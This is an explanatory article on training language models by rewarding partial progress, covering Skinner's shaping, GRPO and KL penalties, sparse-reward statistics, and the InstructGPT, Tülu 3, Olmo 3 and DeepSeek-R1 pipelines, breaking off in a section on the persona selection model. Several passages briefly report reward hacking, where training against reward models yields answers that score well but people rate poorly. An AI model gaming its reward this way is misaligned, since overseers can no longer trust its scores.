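# Training language models by reinforcing partial progress

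## What does it mean to reinforce partial progress?

Reinforcing partial progress means rewarding a learner for behaviour that falls short of a goal but comes closer to it than the learner usually gets. The practice comes from animal training, and researchers now use it on large language models. In any training by reward, a reward can strengthen only what the learner actually does, and the learner may rarely or never do what the trainer wants. With language models, engineers address this problem by giving credit for parts of a task, setting easier tasks first, or starting the model partway through a solution.

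### Skinner's pigeon

The standard description of the method comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how the consequences of behaviour change its frequency (operant conditioning). Suppose a trainer wants a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer first gives food whenever the bird turns slightly toward the spot, from anywhere in the cage. The bird starts to turn that way more often. The trainer then withholds food until the bird moves slightly toward the spot, then until it stands closer and closer to it, then until it moves its head forward, and finally until its beak touches the spot. This usually takes two or three minutes with a bird that already knows the cage and the food tray.

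Psychologists call the procedure shaping, or reinforcement by successive approximation. The trainer rewards behavior that comes closer to the goal and stops rewarding behavior that was good enough before. If a slight turn kept earning food, the bird would have no reason to turn further.

Skinner claimed that the procedure can produce complex behaviour that would otherwise never appear. The probability of the final response is very low at first, and "in some cases it may even be zero". He argued that the procedure works because behaviour is continuous. A pigeon walking about holds its head at a range of heights. If a trainer gives food only for the higher positions, the whole range shifts upward. Heights that used to be exceptional become ordinary, and the trainer can reward new exceptions. The bird never does something very different from what it did a moment earlier. A trainer could instead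 wait, perhaps for days or weeks, for a complete peck and reward that. This also works, but less well, because the early steps of the sequence receive less reinforcement than they could.

Skinner allowed one exception to this account. Once the pigeon brings its head close to the spot, the peck generally appears fully formed rather than developing gradually. Either the bird learned to peck long before, or the movement evolved. Shaping brought the pigeon to a place where an existing skill could earn food, which is a smaller achievement than building the skill from nothing. Language model researchers call this issue coverage, meaning the probability that a model already assigns to the desired behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

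The early demonstrations support this. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, dates Skinner's first shaping by hand to 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, though he had studied successive approximation before then. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* describes how he taught a pigeon there to swat a small wooden ball down a toy bowling alley. In 1952 the magazine *LOOK* brought Skinner a young Dalmatian and asked him to make her run up a wall. He put horizontal stripes on the wall to judge the height of her jumps and taught her that a camera flash meant a cube of beef. He then set off the flash whenever she jumped high enough, raising the required height as she improved. The training took twenty minutes. Peterson attributes this partly to luck, since Dalmatians are notorious jumpers, and doubts that every breed would have jumped so high so soon.

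### How reward changes a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights across an enormous body of text to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues text, but this training doesn't make it reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Later training is called post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, still one token at a time.

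Unlike both of these stages, reinforcement learning doesn't need a text to imitate. The model makes attempts, something scores each attempt (a person, a program that checks answers, another model), and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains how the field's general terms apply to text. The state is the prompt and the tokens produced so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, the rule that gives each action its probability, is the language model. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, which receives a single number for the whole attempt. When that number depends only on the final result, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is an outcome reward. A partial-progress reward gives some credit to an attempt that gets part of the way.

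How does a number change a model? Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, starts from one line, the policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The expression beginning with $\nabla$ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a score for how well things went. A positive score makes the token more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero leaves the weights unchanged. Only tokens that the model produced enter the calculation, so even a good answer gets no direct reinforcement if it never comes up, just as the pigeon's trainer can't reward a movement the pigeon never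 makes.

The raw reward would make a poor $\Psi$. If every attempt at a prompt scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the update would push all of them up, the worst included. Most methods therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than was to be expected. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, gets the expectation from the model's own performance. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward:

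$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. With an outcome reward, every token in the correct attempt gets the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or a false start.

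Subtracting the group average raises the standard as the model improves, much as Skinner did by hand. Suppose the reward is the number of tests that a piece of code passes. Early in training, passing three tests out of ten may be well above average and get a positive advantage. Once the model usually passes five, an attempt that passes three gets a negative advantage, even though the reward rule hasn't changed. But the standard depends on the model's average, not on the distance to the goal. If all eight attempts pass the same five tests, every advantage is zero and learning stops halfway, much as a pigeon might keep making only slight turns if those were still rewarded.

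One more part of the usual set-up bears on rare behaviour. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model drifts away from it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the combined score is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. One might expect such a penalty to rule out teaching a model anything it hardly ever did before. It need not, because the cost grows only with the logarithm. To turn a behaviour with a probability of 0.5% into a certainty costs at least ln 200, or about 5.3 units. At an illustrative $\beta$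 of 0.05 that takes 0.26 off a reward of 1. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million the figure is 0.69. The penalty still leaves the behaviour worth having; the trouble lies in finding it in the first place.

### When success is rare

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.5%, attempts come in groups of eight, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.995⁸, or about 96.1%. When that happens, every reward equals the group average of zero, so all eight advantages are zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still has an effect. On average, the model needs about 200 attempts, or 25 groups, to produce one success to reinforce.

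The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds has a name of its own, pass@k, so the figure of 3.9% is this model's pass@8 on the problem. A group in which every attempt succeeds teaches nothing either. The share of groups that carry any signal is therefore $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$, where $p$ is the success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
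|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.64% |

Larger groups raise the odds, but they need proportionally more computation. The groups of 64 use eight times as much and, at the bottom of the table, produce eight times as many successes. No group size helps when the success rate is zero. The calculation also assumes that all the problems are equally hard. An average of 0.5% across a set of problems might mean that the model solves one problem in forty a fifth of the time and never solves the rest. In that case, only about 2% of groups carry a signal, and all of them come from the same few problems.

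Success rates this low are not unusual. Yang and colleagues point out that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For example, if a fairly competent model gets each step right 77% of the time, its chance of getting all the steps right in a twenty-step problem is 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%.

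### Three remedies

One remedy is to give credit for parts of the task. In this imaginary problem, the score could be the number of correct steps before the first mistake. The average attempt would then score a little over 3, and all eight attempts would tie in fewer than one group in 100,000. Almost every group therefore gives the model something to learn from, even though almost none contains a full solution. This method requires a scorer that can distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. For code, tests can do part of this. For reasoning in prose, the usual scorer is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution.

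Training on easier tasks first changes the problems but not the reward. On a five-step problem of the same kind, the model succeeds 27% of the time, and 92% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If practice on such problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, its success rate on the twenty-step problem rises from 0.5% to 12%, and about 65% of groups then provide a training signal. This gain depends on whether skill at short problems carries over to long ones, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

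Another method is to start the model partway through a solution. If the model gets the first fifteen steps of a correct solution and writes the last five, it again succeeds 27% of the time at first. As it improves, the starting point moves back toward the beginning. Animal trainers use a related method called backward chaining, in which the animal learns the last action of a sequence first. Starting the model partway requires a worked solution, which doesn't exist for problems that nobody has solved.

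Yang and colleagues class all of these as forms of curriculum learning. A curriculum is a rule that decides which tasks, or how much help, the model gets at each stage. In the reward-based version, training begins with frequent partial credit and later rewards only complete success. This is the nearest equivalent of Skinner's procedure, since the trainer withdraws the earlier rewards. In much work on partial credit, the trainer never withdraws them. The similar-sounding term "reward shaping" is broader. It means adding any further rewards to the one that defines the task in order to speed up learning, and these may stay in place throughout training.

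### Proposals from a rodent laboratory

If shaping carries over from animals to language models, other animal training techniques might too. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes six candidates. Its author, a neuroscientist who writes as foodforthought, has twenty years' experience training rats and mice but says they have no expertise in AI. The post contains no experiments. The author left out shaping and chaining as part of a group of techniques that seemed either widely used already or less promising.

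Two of the ideas address the weakness noted above, that a single score at the end of an attempt applies equally to every token. An animal that gets food at the end of a trial may not connect it with the right action. Trainers therefore mark the moment of the right action with a click or a beep, and the food can follow some seconds later. The equivalent for a language model would be feedback on the particular token or passage where the reasoning went right or wrong. In the update equation, $\Psi_t$ would vary along the response. Process reward models already aim to do this, so the suggestion mostly supports existing work.

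The other idea is to redo a failed trial. When a rat picks the wrong door, the experimenter shows it where the food was and immediately repeats the same trial. For a language model, foodforthought suggests backing up to just before the reasoning went wrong, letting the model continue from there, and rewarding a better continuation. A human trainer might also choose a better answer from the model's ten next most probable ones, because the model is already close to producing it. The hope is that redoing a trial will mainly change the weights responsible for the error. This is partly justified, because when several continuations start from the same unfinished text, that text acts as part of the prompt and the update applies only to the tokens that follow. But the same weights help produce every token, so confining an update to certain tokens doesn't confine it to certain weights. The redo surely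 does improve the odds of success, for the same reason that starting partway through any problem does.

The author most favours starting feedback early, as soon as a model shows any recognisably good or bad behaviour, because young mammals learn more easily and with longer-lasting effect than adults. The table above counts against this, because earlier models succeed less often on anything that requires a long correct answer, and fewer of their groups have a signal. A graded judgement of tone or manners would be less affected. The remaining proposals are about generalising a habit, keeping it from generalising too far, and preventing its extinction, which is the fading of a response that no longer earns a reward. The author first wrote as if models kept learning from each user after release, but corrected this when readers pointed out that developers normally fix the weights at release.

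### Where the analogy with animals is weak

*The New Associationism* (2026) compares classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, to the next-token prediction that produces a base model. It compares operant conditioning to reinforcement learning, parts of which were inspired by psychology. These comparisons are reasonable in broad terms but fit less well in the details.

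*A Primer on Operant Conditioning*, also by foodforthought, lists what the method requires of an animal: the animal must want the outcome, connect that outcome with its own action, and be able to rely on the cue. A policy-gradient update does not require the model to want anything. After the attempt ends, an algorithm uses the reward to scale the weight change, and in the ordinary setup the reward never appears in the text the model processes. Explanations based on the animal's experience therefore do not transfer, even where the technique does. The post on fine-tuning attributes the success of repeated trials partly to the rat's regret at missing food. That reason does not apply to a language model, so the case for the redo depends on where the update is applied. The case for early training is even weaker, because the author attributes the plasticity of young mammals to their dependence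 on parents, and a neural network has no such evolutionary history.

Failure also affects pigeons and language models differently. When a pigeon's food stops coming, the bird usually goes through a burst of varied behaviour, from which the trainer picks the next approximation to reward. A language model that fails all eight attempts at a prompt gets an update of zero, so its next eight attempts come from exactly the same distribution, unless training on other prompts has changed the model meanwhile. Engineers have to add the variety themselves, for instance by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting exploration as broad but undirected. Because failure alone doesn't make a language model vary its behaviour, partial credit matters more for it than the comparison with animals would suggest.

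An engineer can restart a language model from the same weights and the same text any number of times, whereas a trainer cannot return a rat to the exact condition it was in before it chose a door, because the rat remembers the first trial. Group-relative advantage depends on these restarts. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a similar freedom to adapt the yoked design from animal learning, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. It applies the design to two copies of one language model, where the experimenter can also take steps that are impossible with animals.

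## How is a text predictor turned into an assistant?

A base model holds much of the knowledge an assistant needs, but it doesn't consistently respond with an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without any post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with "George W. Bush" but doesn't stop there, because web pages seldom do. It goes on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, followed by an executive order, a gambling law, what looks like a search query about plant breeders' rights, and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, answers the same prompt in two sentences, giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

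A text predictor can do worse with questions and instructions, because on the web one question often follows another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. The model can therefore already answer, though unreliably, at least when the question is short, and every later stage of training can build on that ability.

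### An assistant made by a prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made a base model act as a rudimentary assistant without changing its weights. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A program placed these before the user's question, which was formatted the same way, and had the model continue the document. The most likely continuation was another helpful reply. The model would then go on to write the label that introduces the human's next turn, and the program stopped it there.

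The researchers tested this on about 200 pairs of answers, in which the model had to favour the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The prompt improved the choices, more so in larger models. The prompted models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt contained a refusal. On tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models perform worse but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights.

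When paid contractors chatted with the models and compared them, the team left out base models with no prompt because they would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or end their turn. Contractors can't rate the helpfulness of replies that a model doesn't produce, so the team needed at least a crude assistant before it could collect human judgements.

A long prompt uses up part of the text that a model can process at once. Askell and colleagues therefore moved its effect into the weights, by a method they called context distillation. They trained a new model $p_\theta$ to minimise

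$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the set of conversations and $X$ is ordinary text. The new model learns to give, without the conversations, the probabilities that the old one gave with them. Training on the conversations themselves would teach something different. If a model reads the numbers from 1 to 63, it expects 64 next. If it trains on that list, it gets better at continuing such a list, but it doesn't open a new document with 64. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, in about 53% of comparisons, so the transfer lost a little.

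Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits, because it may only draw out some blend of what the training text contains. A prompted model could imply that it can book a flight, for example, because a human assistant could. They wanted models to learn what to avoid as well as what to do, so they compared training on good examples with training to score both better and worse ones. On three datasets where quality comes in degrees, such as summaries, the models trained to score picked the better text much more accurately, and their lead tended to grow with model size. Scoring helped little where answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. The experiment measured how well models judge text, not how well they write it, but it suggests that comparisons help most where there are many grades between bad and good, which is also where there are the most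 intermediate results to give partial credit for.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement

Ouyang and colleagues combined good examples and comparisons in a three-step procedure that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lambert calls this the accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who supplied the human judgement.

The contractors began by writing good answers to prompts, and OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. Customers didn't often send instructions to GPT-3, so the contractors made up the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained early models on the contractors' answers to these prompts and let customers try the models in a web interface. The instructions customers typed there became the main source of prompts for later models.

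Supervised fine-tuning is the policy-gradient update from the previous section with every $\Psi_t$ set to 1 and the contractor's tokens in place of the model's own. Using the contractor's tokens removes the coverage problem, because the update can raise the probability of the contractor's answer even if the model would never have sampled it.

A demonstration shows one good answer, but it gives no information about how much worse the other possible answers are. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team used these to train a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned language model that outputs a single score instead of token probabilities. Its loss was

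$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's weights, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The reward model gives the answers the scores $r_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, in which case training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

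This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The team set the zero point so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. A positive score therefore roughly means that an answer is better than what a contractor would have written.

The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72% of the time, and other contractors' choices 70% of the time. The reward model was thus about as reliable as one more contractor, and some of its errors were presumably differences of taste.

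Reinforcement learning then needed prompts but no further human labels. For each of about 31,000 prompts, the model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights. PPO resembles GRPO, but it estimates the expected score with an additional network instead of averaging over a group of attempts. The team subtracted the usual KL penalty from the score, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. They also mixed in ordinary next-token training on web text, because without it the model got worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising the KL penalty instead didn't fully fix this.

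The reward model's score is a partial-progress reward. A reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score, so even among eight bad answers, the least bad gets a positive advantage. The judges only need to recognise which answer is better, so no one has to have produced an ideal one.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full-size GPT-3. A good prompt improved GPT-3's answers, training on demonstrations worked better than the prompt, and adding reinforcement learning worked better still. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time,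 compared with 41% for GPT-3.

These figures measure agreement with a particular group of contractors, who worked from OpenAI's written instructions and were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, showed about the same preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of its own judges. However, both groups came from the same vendors.

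Some of the quirks did get through. InstructGPT said that too many factors were involved to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, though it listed complete obliteration among the possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling contractors to reward humility, which would have taught the reward model to score hedging highly. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training harder against it can produce answers that score well but that people would rate poorly.

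### A pipeline with every stage in the open

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how developers built on this recipe with more rounds of training, data written by models as well as people, and several training objectives. The Tülu 3 project tried to make such methods public, because most successful developers published little about theirs. Lambert, who worked on it, says it used about a million example answers, a million preference pairs, and 10,000 prompts for a final round of reinforcement learning. Frontier models such as GPT-4o wrote most of the example answers. By 2024, an open project could copy existing assistants instead of asking people to imagine what a good assistant would write.

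Tülu 3's final stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. The reward is again all-or-nothing and based on the outcome, but by this point the two earlier stages have made correct answers more common.

For the preference stage, many open projects replaced the reward model and PPO with direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each pair of answers it minimises

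$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO's loss is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. Training raises that quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers during training. For the same reason, it isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The answer pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so they may come to contain mistakes that the model no longer makes.

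*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion weights, released with the data and intermediate versions from every stage. The team starts preparing the model to be an assistant before post-training. After nearly six trillion tokens of mostly natural text, the base model trains on another 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning. The result is still a base model, but some of the text it learned to predict looks like the work of an assistant, so its coverage of that behaviour is higher when post-training starts.

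The team developed three lines of models from this base. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team trained it with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reports gains at each stage. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and briefly. Olmo 3 RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so researchers can study the effect of that stage alone.

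*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, among the 7-billion-weight models, Instruct starts from Think after supervised fine-tuning rather than from the base model. Instruct then trains on examples without the visible reasoning. The reinforcement learning stage uses a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) |
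|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 13,000 prompts | about 1 million | about 2.2 million |
| Comparisons | rankings for 33,000 prompts | about 1 million pairs | about 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, scores from a reward model | about 10,000 prompts, verifiable rewards | about 105,000 prompts, verifiable rewards |

Ettinger and colleagues claim that their preference pairs improve the model's reasoning more than example answers alone can, and so prepare it for reinforcement learning. The combined effect of all the training stages is easier to see than the contribution of each one. The 32-billion-weight base model scores 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Olmo 3.1 Think, the longest-trained version, scores 96.2%. The two scores come from different test suites, so the gap is only a rough measure of the improvement. The base model could already solve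 a good part of the problems.

The order of the stages varies. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

### Leaving out the demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much the first stage matters by omitting it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the company trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers suspected that human examples would hold the model back, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking that good reasoning needs.

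R1-Zero had no demonstrations, but each of its training prompts began by describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks first and then answers, with markers around each part. The question followed, and the prompt ended where the assistant's reply should begin. This is Askell and colleagues' method reduced to a few sentences. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, which a program could check, and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. A wrong answer could therefore earn partial credit for its format, but none for its reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including models that score separate steps, because it had found them open to reward hacking.

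On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Training did not directly reward any of these behaviors. Checking and backtracking spread because attempts that contained them ended in correct answers more often.

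Such a sparse reward was enough because the model already succeeded 15.6% of the time at the start of training. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. At that success rate, about 93% of these groups would contain at least one correct attempt, if all the questions were equally hard and the training problems were like those of the competition. DeepSeek points out that its base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is good evidence that a capable base model can learn to solve problems with checkable answers without demonstrations, but weak evidence about behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

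R1-Zero lacked most of what makes an assistant pleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was poor at writing and at open-ended questions. Its training had not rewarded improvement in any of these areas. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in four stages.

The team first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable reasoning examples, called "cold start" data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that these included R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek speaks of thousands of examples, while Lambert puts the number above 100,000, and the exact composition is unknown. The team then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, adding a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The language reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier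 to read.

The team then collected successful attempts from the resulting model and used them as new example answers, a method called rejection sampling. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports 600,000 correct reasoning samples and about 200,000 other samples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* adds that this fine-tuning started from the base model instead of continuing from the previous stage.

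A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek's own chat model judged which answers were more helpful. It compared each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled, and the team kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

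*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for the model after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. AIME and CNMO, its Chinese counterpart, are mathematics competitions.

| Version | Most recent training | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 |
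|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning from the base model | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 | 88.1 |
| R1 Dev1 | cold-start examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| R1 Dev3 | 800,000 selected examples, from the base model | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

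The scores for following instructions and for general answers rise at every stage. In mathematics, however, Dev1 reached 59.0% on AIME without any reinforcement learning of its own, up from the base model's 15.6%. Demonstrations thus taught Dev1 in one stage much of what R1-Zero had learned over 10,400 steps of trial and error, though some of those demonstrations would not have existed without R1-Zero's trials.

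Results on CNMO give some support to DeepSeek's suspicion about human examples, since even the finished R1 scores nine points below R1-Zero. The comparison isn't clean, because R1 also had the language reward and differed in other parts of its training. R1 scores slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and accepting the lower CNMO score was clearly worthwhile for a product.

### Pipelines in 2026

The best-documented change since then is in how developers combine skills. Lambert describes a pattern first set out in the technical report for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers start with one general round of supervised fine-tuning. From that model they make several specialists, one for each domain, with further fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. They then train a single student model on feedback from all the specialists, a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Kimi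 K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. GLM-5's training also ends with on-policy distillation, after three successive stages of reinforcement learning.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This combines the strengths of reinforcement learning, where the model trains on text it produces, including its mistakes, and supervised fine-tuning, where every token gets its own correction. But it requires a teacher that already has the skill, so developers must first train the specialist teachers by other means.

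Lambert stresses that laboratories are far from agreeing on this method, and that the developers of leading closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude haven't published their full procedures. Still, reinforcement learning has become a larger part of the work. For InstructGPT, it took about 1.6% as much computation as the original training of GPT-3. Lambert puts the figure for R1 at about 5%. By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, the extra three weeks of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think alone took about 8% as much computing time as the team had reserved for everything before them.

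### Is this successive approximation?

Turning a text predictor into an assistant clearly reinforces partial progress in one respect. Each stage makes the model produce the kind of behaviour that the next stage rewards, often enough for that stage to sample it. If OpenAI's contractors had ranked GPT-3's lists of further story requests, the rankings would have taught the reward model little about good stories. Most of the answers they actually ranked came from models already trained on demonstrations. Similarly, training with a program that checks final answers requires a model that already gets some right. Olmo 3's developers applied the same reasoning one stage earlier when they put instructions into the base model's training text.

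Skinner also stopped rewarding behaviour that had earlier been good enough. InstructGPT's training resembles this less closely, because its reward model stayed the same throughout a training run and the standard rose only with the model's own expected score. Collecting new comparisons from the improved model and training a new reward model on them is closer to what Skinner did. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop but used it sparingly. Meta later documented five rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback for Llama 2. New comparisons matter because judgements about clumsy answers may be little help in deciding which of two good answers is better.

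Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reinforce partial progress. It shows the model the whole target at once, without first rewarding approximations to it. Skinner couldn't give his pigeon a finished peck to copy, and an animal trainer has to shape every new pigeon from the beginning. A language model, however, can learn by imitation a behaviour that another model found by trial and error. In DeepSeek's third stage, a fresh copy of the base model learned directly from the best attempts of a model that had needed long training to make them. The copy did better than that model on AIME, probably because the team had kept only the correct attempts.

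How much of this sequence a model needs depends on what the base model can already do. Fourteen invented conversations were enough to produce a recognisable assistant, and a few sentences of description to start training R1-Zero. One interpretation, called the persona selection model, is that post-training mainly selects a character the base model could already play.

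## Does post-training build the assistant or select it?

One view is that post-training builds the assistant. Each example or reward changes the model's behaviour slightly, and politeness, honesty and refusals are habits that accumulate from many such changes. Another view is that the base model can already write a helpful character among many others, and post-training makes that character the default. The two views imply different things about behaviour that no one trained. Habits should extend to situations like those in training, whereas selecting a character should also bring out that character's other traits.

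### The persona selection model

The fullest statement of the second answer is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that to continue a novel or a quarrel on a web forum, a language model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. By the end of pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, it can therefore simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, based on real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and a chatbot's users mainly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work by Andreas, Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and others, including the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist.

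In the more formal version, a base model contains an implicit distribution over characters that the Assistant might be, such as a helpful one, a rude one or a manipulative one. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. It adds weight to the characters who would respond that way and takes weight from the others. Bayes' rule expresses the idea for a character $c$:

$$P(c \mid x,y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x,c)$$

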